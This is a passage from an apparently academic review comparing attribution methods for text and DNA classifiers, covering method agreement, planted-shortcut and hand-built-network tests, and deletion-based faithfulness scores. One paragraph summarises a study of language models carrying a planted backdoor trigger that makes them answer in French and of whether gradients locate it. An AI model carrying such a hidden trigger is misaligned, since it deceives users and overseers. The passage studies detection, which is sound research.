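| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, SST-2 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is lower for more complex models and tasks. In their breakdown, the task seems to matter only for the BiLSTM, since DistilBERT's explanations agree poorly on both kinds of task. The BiLSTM's high agreement on sentiment is consistent with the close agreement that Ancona and colleagues found in a nearly linear network for film reviews. Comparing two sentences depends more on how words combine than classifying sentiment does.

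The disagreement may not all come from differences between the methods. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients, and the last row shows that the two rank tokens almost identically in the BiLSTM but have a τ of only 0.50 in DistilBERT. Some of DistilBERT's low agreement probably comes from approximation error, or from explanations that change a lot with small changes in the calculation.

On long texts, τ can also be low when two methods agree well on the words that matter. Suppose two methods rank the ten most important tokens of a 200-token review identically and order the other 190 at random. A user shown only the top ten words highlighted would see no difference between the methods. But about 90% of all token pairs are between those 190 tokens, so τ averages only 0.10, almost exactly the figure for LIME and integrated gradients on IMDb.

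This can't explain all the results. Sentences in SST-2 have about 20 tokens, so if two methods agreed on the top three and ordered the rest at random, τ would average 0.28. LIME and integrated gradients reach 0.29 on SST-2 in DistilBERT, but six of the eight pairs of methods are below 0.07, so the methods in those pairs probably disagree about the top words too.

*THERMOSTAT* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) partly repeated the experiment with the full-size BERT. The τ between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.03 on IMDb and 0.10 on MultiNLI, one of the sentence-pair tasks. Neely and colleagues got 0.11 and 0.18 with DistilBERT. Feldhus and colleagues pooled the tokens of every text into one ranking, so their τ also depends on how scores compare between texts. Their lower figures therefore don't necessarily mean that the methods agree less on the larger model.

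### Agreement on the top tokens

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods (plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP) on an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. They used 7,600 test texts and compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement, which counts a word only if both methods put it in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but that overstates it, because two methods can select the same word but rank it differently. Random rankings of a 44-word text would score about 0.02.

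Top-11 overlap was higher, reaching 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient × input, or about seven of 11 words, compared with 0.25 for random selections. The gradient methods' rankings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME's rank correlations with other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

The results also depend on k. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that a low k can exclude important tokens and a high k inflates agreement. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposes choosing k separately for each method and text. It counts a token as important if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the average for the text.

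They tested this on DistilBERT, trained to judge pairs of sentences, with six attribution methods. Their measure, agreement@k, takes every token that at least one method selects, and averages the share of methods that select it. When two methods each select k tokens and have m in common, this comes to

agreement@k = k/(2k − m)

The score therefore ranges from 0.5 for two selections with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, so a score of 0.6 shows little agreement.

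With a fixed k, LIME agreed most with Partition SHAP, which also masks tokens but uses the results to estimate Shapley values. Integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed least with the rest. Krishna and colleagues found closer agreement among gradient methods than between LIME and KernelSHAP, so neither result seems safe to generalise to other models and tasks.

Choosing k per text raised agreement mainly for the two methods that agreed least:

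| Gain over a fixed k of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The method of Kamp and colleagues did not improve agreement over a fixed k above 5. Part of its improvement over k = 4 may come from selecting more tokens. It selected an average of 7.3 tokens for integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP, out of about 21. Two random selections of those sizes would score roughly 0.58, compared with 0.55 for two random selections of four tokens, a difference as large as the gains over k = 4. The method may still be a sensible way to decide how many words to highlight, but it removes little of the disagreement.

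### Is agreement a sign of quality?

If two methods disagree, the one that agrees with more of the others can seem more trustworthy. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, applied this kind of test to attention weights, which many people had read as a measure of which words mattered. They reasoned that if attention were a faithful explanation, the weights should correlate with established measures of importance, so they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion that deletes one word at a time.

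In BiLSTMs, the correlations were mostly modest. On IMDb, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the figures were around 0.1. The τ between attention and leave-one-out averaged about 0.3. The τ between gradients and leave-one-out was on average more than 0.2 higher, so around 0.5, although SNLI was an exception.

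That is the most direct evidence here on how well gradients and occlusion agree on trained text classifiers. The gradient score is the size of the derivative with respect to a word's presence, which for embeddings is the absolute value of gradient × input. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing it, so the figure could differ for a gradient through the whole network.

Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of a method's quality. They argue that it assumes an unobserved ideal ranking exists and that methods are better the more closely they correlate with it. But a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. People may not have one ideal ranking in mind either. For example, if two words together reveal that one sentence contradicts another, it's unclear which word should rank first. Neely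 and colleagues conclude that, without a known correct ranking, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

Jain and Wallace anticipated part of this. They say that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. As a control, they also tested simple classifiers that average their word representations, and found that attention correlated with gradients at 0.65 or more on most tasks. Noise among unimportant words therefore can't fully explain the low correlations in BiLSTMs. An explanation that agrees with other measures in a simple network but not in a more complex one deserves suspicion.

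The explanation closest to the others isn't necessarily the best one. In the DistilBERT experiment, attention had an average τ of 0.17 with the five other methods, while those methods averaged 0.11 among themselves. Judged by agreement, attention would be better supported than integrated gradients or LIME. Developers can also increase agreement by changing the classifier. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the explanations of their model disagree. High agreement in such a model is partly a result of that training.

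Practitioners also have no settled way of choosing between explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were based on intuition about the features. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. Of the fourteen participants who said they met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study was small, and it used tabular data with seven features, so participants might have given other reasons if the data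 had been text.

### Adding sufficient subsets

None of these experiments includes a method that looks for sufficient subsets. The beer-review experiment by Carter and colleagues does, and it covers all three families if integrated gradients can stand in for gradient saliency. They trained an LSTM to predict how highly a reviewer rated a beer's aroma, and explained its strongly positive and strongly negative predictions. SIS found its own subsets. For the other methods, Carter and colleagues passed each method's ranking of the words to FindSIS, the restoring step of the SIS search. They repeated this with networks for appearance and palate. The table gives the share of the text that each method needed:

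| Method | Aroma, median | Aroma, maximum | Appearance, median | Palate, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Occlusion order | 5.1% | 18.3% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| LIME order | 7.2% | 84.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Integrated gradients order | 7.7% | 89.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

In a 130-word review, the aroma medians correspond to about 5, 7, 9 and 10 words. SIS has an advantage in this comparison because it searches directly for a small set of words that keeps the prediction, while the attribution methods were designed for other purposes. The gap between SIS and occlusion is fairly small, and both used the same mask.

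Integrated gradients and LIME had further disadvantages. For integrated gradients, Carter and colleagues added up the absolute values of each word's scores, so a word that counted strongly against the prediction ranked as high as one that strongly supported it. Restoring such a word could weaken the prediction, which may be why one review needed 89.7% of its text. LIME computed its scores by deleting words, but the test replaced them with the average embedding.

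Carter and colleagues also limited the other methods to as many words as SIS had used. The classifier's score on those words alone then often fell well short of the threshold. A selection that falls short must differ from the SIS subset by at least one word, but it might differ by only one. We can infer even less about overlap from the lengths, since a 5-word subset might lie entirely inside a 10-word selection or share nothing with it. The paper doesn't report how many words the methods had in common.

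Masking a single word lowered the aroma prediction by a median of 0.011 for words in SIS subsets and 0.021 for words selected by occlusion. If SIS took the top few words in the occlusion order, its median should be at least as high. This suggests indirectly that SIS selects some words that have little effect when masked alone, which would be expected if the review contains redundant evidence or if words work together. The medians cover many reviews, so they can't show how often this happens in a single review.

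### Subsets on models with known weights

Lopardo and Garreau, in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, compared LIME with Anchors on classifiers with rules simple enough to read. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave each a positive weight, with the largest on "good". Anchors returned only "good", which is enough by itself for a positive label.

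They also used logistic models, in which each word adds a known amount to the score. This let them check how well each method recovered the words that contributed most. For each review they took as many top words as the anchor contained, and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number in either set:

| Compared with the true top words | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDb |
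| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

These figures also limit how far LIME and Anchors can agree with each other. LIME's words are so close to the true ones that their average similarity to the anchors can be at most 0.28 on IMDb, 0.34 on Yelp and 0.71 on the restaurant reviews.

A sufficient subset and a list of top words can differ a lot even when the classifier just adds up evidence. But this may not hold for SIS, because its first subset in such a model consists of the words that contribute most. SIS should therefore select nearly the same words as LIME here, and the low similarity for Anchors is probably due more to its random sampling and its bias toward short rules.

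### Newer and larger models

The most recent measurements are from DNA models. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three pretrained models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to predict where five proteins bind. They compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, in-silico mutagenesis (the DNA counterpart of occlusion) and the Categorical Jacobian, which scores a position by how strongly the model's predictions link it to other positions.

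Mutagenesis and LIME, which both alter the input, had the highest average ρ of any pair, at 0.373. Integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian were almost uncorrelated, at −0.021. But on the 20 highest-scoring bases, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494. These two methods compare activations or gradients with a baseline.

If the overlap is similar from one sequence to the next, a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 means that about 13 of each method's 20 positions are shared. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which understates the agreement because the Jaccard similarity divides by all the positions that either method selected. Even so, a biologist who used only one method would miss many of the positions that another would highlight. Most would not discover this, since 86% of the 3,575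 genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed used a single explanation method.

*PLEX* (2025) reports that its method chose the same top word as LIME almost 80% of the time on an emotion-detection task. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. But PLEX learns from existing importance scores, so its agreement with LIME is not independent evidence. Work on larger language models tends to measure faithfulness rather than agreement. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) both test attribution methods on models as large as Llama-3.1-70B and rank the methods by faithfulness scores, but two methods can get similar scores from quite different tokens.

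No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared gradients, occlusion and a subset method on the same text classifier. The best evidence on all three is still the beer-review experiment, which used an LSTM and did not measure how many words the methods had in common.

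## Which methods find the right tokens when the answer is known?

Two methods that agree may both be wrong, so the developer can't rely on agreement to decide which score for "eastwood" to believe. The developer could check the scores against the tokens the classifier actually uses, but for ordinary classifiers those aren't known. Researchers have therefore built cases in which they know, or have good reason to believe, which tokens the network uses. These cases range from sums simple enough to check by hand to real DNA.

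### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to do arithmetic. Each position in a sequence holds two numbers, one of which is zero. The nonzero number is in the first slot at two random positions and in the second slot everywhere else. The network has to ignore the second slot and return the sum of the two nonzero numbers in the first. In another version of the task, it returns their difference. For the sequence (0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), the sum is 1.4 and the difference is 0.4.

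They trained 50 networks for each task, all with a single hidden unit and almost no error on test sequences. On addition, a good explanation should give each of the two relevant numbers a score that has a 100% correlation with the number itself. On subtraction, the correlation for the second number should be −100%. All other positions should score zero.

| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of scores on the two right positions |
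| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, gradient × input | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Addition, occlusion | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, gradient × input | 98% | −99% | 98% |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 99% | −69% | 25% |

The test sequences had 13 or 14 positions, so spreading the scores evenly would put about 15% on the two correct positions. On subtraction, occlusion did only slightly better than that.

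Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and handles inputs poorly when one is missing. That could explain the weak correlation for the second number, but not why three quarters of the scores went to other positions, since masking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place.

The mask may be the reason, because no position in the training data held a pair of zeros. The irrelevant numbers were randomly positive or negative in the addition task but always between 0.5 and 1 in the subtraction task, so the subtraction network could have come to depend on a steady positive input to keep its memory stable. If so, occlusion would be measuring the network's real reaction to an input that never occurs in the data.

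The test favors gradient × input, which is exact for linear functions such as sums and differences. The plain gradient is at a disadvantage because its size doesn't depend on the numbers themselves. Arras and colleagues left it out of their results because it did poorly. Layer-wise relevance propagation did almost perfectly on both tasks with one rule for handling the LSTM's gates, but three other rules failed even on addition.

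### Networks with weights set by hand

Even a tiny trained network may compute a sum in an unexpected way. To rule this out, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, skipped training and set every weight by hand. The networks solve three tasks perfectly:

- decide whether a string has more a's than b's
- decide whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, where other letters may come in between
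- predict which closing bracket must come next

The counting network has one memory cell, which goes up for every *a* and down for every *b*. Hao built two networks for the second task, one that keeps seven counters and one that imitates an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. The bracket network stores the brackets that are still open.

Hao tested occlusion, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation, and each failed in at least one case. On the counting task, occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly gave positive scores to a's and negative scores to b's. Plain gradients gave every token a score of zero, only because Hao added up signed derivatives, which cancelled out. The L2 norm would have given every token the same nonzero score.

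The string "aacb" contains ab as a subsequence, so Hao expects an explanation to give both a's and the b nonzero scores and the c a score of zero. On the network with counters, occlusion and gradient × input gave both a's zero, since either a is enough to make ab. Occlusion tests whether a symbol is necessary, and neither a is, so whether this counts as a failure depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

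The methods have more serious trouble with the network that imitates an automaton. Plain gradients, gradient × input and relevance propagation scored only the last letter of a string that contained one of the pairs. Occlusion failed because a vector of zeros returns this network to its starting state, so masking one letter also erases everything before it. Masking the c in "aacb" leaves the network with only the b and changes its answer, so the irrelevant c gets a nonzero score. Masking the first a leaves "acb", which gives the same answer, so that a gets a score of zero.

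Both networks give each string of letters the same label, but their occlusion maps differ even though occlusion uses only their outputs. The maps differ because occlusion always puts a vector of zeros in the string, and the networks behave differently on strings that contain one.

Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter from each string, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until none of the four pairs remained. In text, removing words can leave a broken sentence, but here every shortened string is still a valid input. The table shows the average share of the string that had to go, so lower is better:

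| Method | Network with counters | Network imitating an automaton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 96% |
| Plain gradient | 98% | 96% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible order | 43% | 43% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did no better than chance on the other.

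On the bracket network, all three gradient-based methods gave only zeros, because the network is so saturated that its gradients vanish. Integrated gradients didn't help, although it is meant to cope with saturation. Relevance propagation found the matching bracket, but occlusion found it only some of the time.

Nearly identical networks can also get different maps. In the network with counters, each step has size tanh(u), where u is a weight. With u at 8, 16 or 64, the steps differ by less than 0.001 and the output for "accb" is 0.762 each time, but integrated gradients produced visibly different maps. The method depends on how a network responds to letters at a fraction of full strength, where the three networks differ even though they match on real strings. Some of the difference between the maps may be numerical. At u = 64, a counter's step reaches 99% of its full size only 4% of the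 way along the path, so evenly spaced samples could miss most of the rise.

Few trained networks are likely to be as saturated as these, but Hao's broader worry still applies. Someone explaining a trained network doesn't know whether it works more like the counters or the automaton, so they can't tell whether their method suits it.

### Sentences from mixed documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built an answer key from real text without manual labelling. They shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them ten at a time and had a trained classifier predict the topic of the result. If the classifier predicts "electronics", the most important word should come from a sentence in an electronics post. An explanation method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest comes from such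 a sentence.

They also used a grammar task, in which a network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb should be singular because of "link", so a method scores a hit if "link" is its top word. The table shows the share of hits. The first two columns use newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and the last covers sentences for which the network predicted the verb correctly:

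| Method | Topics, convolutional network | Topics, LSTM | Verbs, LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 79% | 25% | 63% |
| Gradient × input | 89% | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 89% | 60% | 78% |
| Occlusion, one word | 82% | 60% | 86% |
| Occlusion, seven words | 84% | 74% | 63% |
| LIMSSE | 89% | 83% | 67% |
| Relevance propagation | 89% | 79% | 86% |
| Random word | 21% | 22% | 27% |

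The gradient's L2 norm did barely better than picking a random word on the topic LSTM. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, which have only two classes, it was close to chance for all five network designs. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the norm's lack of a sign, which means it can't separate the words in a mixed document that support the predicted class from those that count against it. The test measures how well a method finds evidence for the label, which a gradient norm was not meant to isolate.

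The best size for the occluded window depends on the task. Widening the window from one word to seven raised the hit rate from 60% to 74% on topics but lowered it from 86% to 63% on verbs. Several words usually indicate a topic, so removing one may change little. Whether a verb is singular or plural often depends on a single noun, and a wide window doesn't separate that noun from its neighbours.

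LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text, fits its linear model to short excerpts of up to six words. It did best overall on mixed documents, but on verbs it did about as well as always choosing the word just before the verb, which scored 66%. A six-word excerpt is often too short to show which noun the verb belongs to.

The answer key is imperfect. A positive review can include a negative sentence, and a network predicting whether a verb is singular or plural can use clues other than the subject. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a good sign of a plural verb, but a method that picks it gets no credit. Poerner and colleagues argue that such errors make the absolute scores unreliable but don't invalidate comparisons between methods. This holds only if the errors affect all methods about equally. A method that correctly identified a network's reliance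 on "few" would score lower than one that simply favoured nouns.

They still prefer this key to human judgement, because annotators can miss words that a classifier relies on. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. Relevance propagation highlighted the name in one such post, but the human annotator hadn't marked it.

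### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues wanted a more certain key without giving up realistic models, so they planted shortcuts in real data. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that a model might learn, such as a single telltale token.
2. Add synthetic examples to a real data set. Each one is a real text with the shortcut inserted at random and its label set to whatever the shortcut dictates. Build a separate test set in which every text contains a shortcut.
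3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens in each test text with every explanation method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The planted tokens are new to the vocabulary, and the synthetic examples make the data set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues tried three types of shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, "#0" or "#1" determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, those tokens determine the label only if another special token is present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both "#0" and "#1" are present and the first one determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't safely rely on either token alone.

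In the step 4 check, the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on the synthetic test sets, so they had learned the shortcuts. The models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Training on mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models were otherwise normal.

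The accuracy check is more convincing for one planted token than for two. Every text in a synthetic test set contains the whole shortcut, so a model that used only the first token of an ordered pair would also score 100%. The ordinary training texts that contain only one of the two tokens make this less likely, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, looking at one token for a single-token shortcut and two for the others. The table averages the published figures over film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb and a set of toxic comments, using the best settings for each method:

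| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For BERT, the L2 norm reached 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations of data set and shortcut, and its worst result was 0.87. For the LSTM, it was close to 0.5 on all six two-token combinations, so it typically found one token and missed the other. On toxic comments with a token in context, finding both meant going down to the 26th token in its ranking on average. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input directly past it, make its gradients less noisy.

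Gradient × input may do poorly on BERT mostly because the signs of its scores are unreliable. If a planted token gets the score with the largest magnitude in the text but its sign is effectively random, it will rank first in about half of the texts and last in the other half, which gives a precision near 0.5. The signed mean of the gradient did about as badly on BERT. On toxic comments with a single planted token, it ranked that token 48th on average, so when it missed the token, it usually ranked it far down the list. If signs are the problem, a developer could find many shortcuts by also looking at strongly negative scores. Unreliable signs would also fit the conflicting scores for "eastwood".

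Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. On BERT, replacing a zero baseline with the mask token raised the average precision of integrated gradients from 0.44 to 0.65, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. For LIME on BERT, increasing the number of masked copies from 100 to 1,000 raised precision from 0.68 to 0.82, but using 3,000 hardly raised it further.

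The experiment did not include occlusion or subset methods, and we can't assume occlusion would perform like LIME. In about half of the synthetic texts, the review's own wording supports the same label as the shortcut. If the model relies on that wording when the shortcut is removed, occlusion could give the planted token a low score. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their tests on texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, but those tests also left out occlusion and subset methods.

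Recent work has planted signals in much larger models, though mostly to study their internal workings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models of up to 8 billion parameters with a planted backdoor, a trigger that makes the model answer in French. It used gradients to score internal features instead of input tokens. In a late layer of the largest model, three features ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But the paper cautions that a feature can have a high gradient score because it helps to produce French text, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. These results also don't show whether a token-level map would find the trigger.

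### Known patterns in DNA

In DNA, known binding patterns can serve as the right answer, so researchers don't have to plant one. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA at short patterns called motifs. The public database JASPAR records many of these motifs, listing the probability of each base at each position. Carter and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network on each of 422 data sets to predict whether a given protein binds to a 101-base sequence. They then ran SIS on the sequences with the highest predictions and compared the selected bases with the protein's motif.

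To do this, they replaced every base outside the selection with an unknown base, lined the result up with the motif, and added up the divergence at each position:

Div(R, M) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ(j)·log(Rᵢ(j)/Mᵢ(j))

Here Rᵢ(j) is the probability of base j at position i according to the selection, and Mᵢ(j) is its probability according to the motif. A selected base adds more the less probable it is under the motif. Outside the motif all four bases are equally likely, so each base selected there adds log 4, or about 1.39.

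SIS selections were closer to the motifs than those based on integrated gradients, LIME or occlusion. Every difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.00001), but with 422 data sets, even a small difference can be significant if it is consistent. The measure also penalises long selections, which puts another method at a disadvantage if its selections were extended until the prediction held, but not if they were limited to the length of the SIS selections.

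A larger concern is that JASPAR motifs describe what a protein binds to in nature, which may not be what the network uses. Carter and colleagues argue that a network this accurate must reflect the biology, but their results on beer reviews count against that. They trained an LSTM and a convolutional network to rate aroma with similar accuracy, and the words sufficient for one were usually not sufficient for the other. Accuracy alone therefore didn't determine which evidence a network used. The LSTM also often based its ratings on different parts of a review from those that people had marked.

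A DNA network could recognise only half of a motif, or use other bases that tend to occur nearby. A faithful explanation would show this and get a worse score. The comparison suggests that SIS is a good tool for a biologist looking for motifs, but it is weaker evidence that SIS is faithful. Still, it would be odd for SIS to be consistently closer to the motifs if the networks did not use them at all.

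Planting motifs in artificial DNA gives more control, and *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) calls this a popular way of testing attribution methods. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) trained one convolutional network on simulated sequences and explained five of them with integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis and a variant of DeepLIFT. The methods disagreed heavily and sometimes gave the planted motifs opposite signs, though five sequences are too few to show how common this is.

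A planted motif is also a reliable answer key only if the network has learned it. In *BaGGLS* (2025), five convolutional networks trained on 35,000 artificial sequences reached an average AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random positive sequence above a random negative one, so a network that had fully learned the rule should have an AUC close to 1. Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring almost perfect accuracy on the planted examples before they test any explanation.

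### When there is nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on these sequences, then used six attribution methods to pick the most important token in each of 1,000 test sequences. Because no position or token carries any information about the label, an unbiased method should choose each position, and each type of token, about equally often.

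None of the methods did so consistently. Kamp and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between a method's choices and an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that always chose the same position would score about 0.92. The table shows the results over ten training runs, with the lowest and highest figures for the three kinds of sequence they tested:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
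| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18–0.37 | 0.05–0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11–0.23 | 0.04–0.16 |
| LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.26 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of six cases. With full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token in ModernBERT, while integrated gradients spread its choices more evenly but preferred full stops. On average, ModernBERT's explanations had about the same position bias as BERT's or less, but more bias towards particular tokens.

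A skewed explanation can still be faithful. A model trained on random labels still turns each sequence into a probability, and that probability may depend more on the first token than on the others. Kamp and colleagues disagree, arguing that a bias in the model should show up in every method, whereas these methods differ on the same model. But the plain gradient measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measures contribution, so both could be right. Either way, when a plain-gradient map highlights the start of a text, a developer should check whether it does the same on texts where the start is irrelevant.

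They also report that the method that differs most from the others tends to be the most biased. This was true in all six cases for position and in four of six for token type. The pattern is partly built into the measures, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it will also be far from them. Deletion scores did not reveal this bias, as they were close to zero for all the methods.

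A follow-up experiment used real text with a clear signal. Each input joined three sentences, either all stating a cause or none stating one, and every possible order was included. The models classified these inputs almost perfectly. For BERT, the top token came somewhat more often from the last sentence than from the others. Position biases were generally smaller than on the random sequences, so strong position bias may be mainly a problem when the input contains little evidence for the model to use.

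### Would the results hold for ordinary classifiers?

A planted shortcut is unusually easy to find because it always predicts the correct label, is new to the vocabulary, and overrides everything else in the text. A shortcut such as an actor's name is weaker and competes with many other words. Bastings and colleagues warn that findings from artificial data or hand-built networks may not carry over to real data sets, and that other shortcuts or models could give different results.

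A simple test can reject a method that works well elsewhere or pass one that doesn't. Occlusion failed on subtraction, but it tied for the best result in the table, at 86%, when Poerner and colleagues used it on an LSTM that predicts verbs. It may have failed on subtraction because the LSTMs trained on the sums had never seen a pair of zeros, a problem specific to that task. Gradient × input was almost perfect on subtraction but scored only 73% on verbs. Arras and colleagues defend simple tests as a minimum requirement, on the grounds that a method that fails on a sum can hardly be trusted on a film review, but these results don't support that argument.

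Results also don't carry over between types of network. The L2 norm was the best method for planted shortcuts in BERT but the worst for two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Developers can't assume that a different transformer will behave like BERT.

The best way to answer this objection is to repeat the test on the model in question, which the protocol of Bastings and colleagues allows. The developer adds the kind of shortcut she suspects to her own data, trains a copy of her classifier on it, and checks which method finds the planted tokens. This still tests only a copy, which would have learned a stronger signal than the one she is worried about.

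A researcher could make the signal more realistic by planting real names in only a few reviews, as Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens did with GPT-2. But their model still classified many reviews correctly after they swapped the actors, so the name did not always determine its prediction. Making a planted shortcut more like a natural one therefore makes it less certain which tokens an explanation should identify.

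## Can faithfulness be measured by deleting tokens?

Deletion tests need no planted tokens, so a developer can run them on her own classifier with ordinary reviews. She deletes the words an explanation highlights and runs the classifier again. If the prediction hardly changes, the explanation has apparently picked the wrong words.

### Two scores and a curve

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that most later studies use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text data sets in which people marked the passages that justify each label. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility, so the benchmark also has two scores for faithfulness, which depend only on the model's outputs. Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, and r for the highlighted tokens:

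comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency score = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a 100-word review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing the ten highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.30, while keeping only those ten gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score are considered better.

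The toy models from earlier show why one score is not enough. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), highlighting x₁ alone gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but a comprehensiveness of 0. In x₁·x₂, the same highlight gives a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 but the worst possible sufficiency score, also 1. Highlighting both tokens makes both scores perfect in either model. So does highlighting every word of any text, as long as the classifier's output on an empty text is low, so the test has to control how many words an explanation may include.

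For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top tokens as people marked on average, or repeat the test at several lengths. In the second version they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. With invented figures for the same review:

| Words removed | Probability | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
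| 20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The average of the six drops is 0.40. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) because the drops measure the space above a plot of the probability against the number of words removed. Many later studies remove one token at a time and average over every step.

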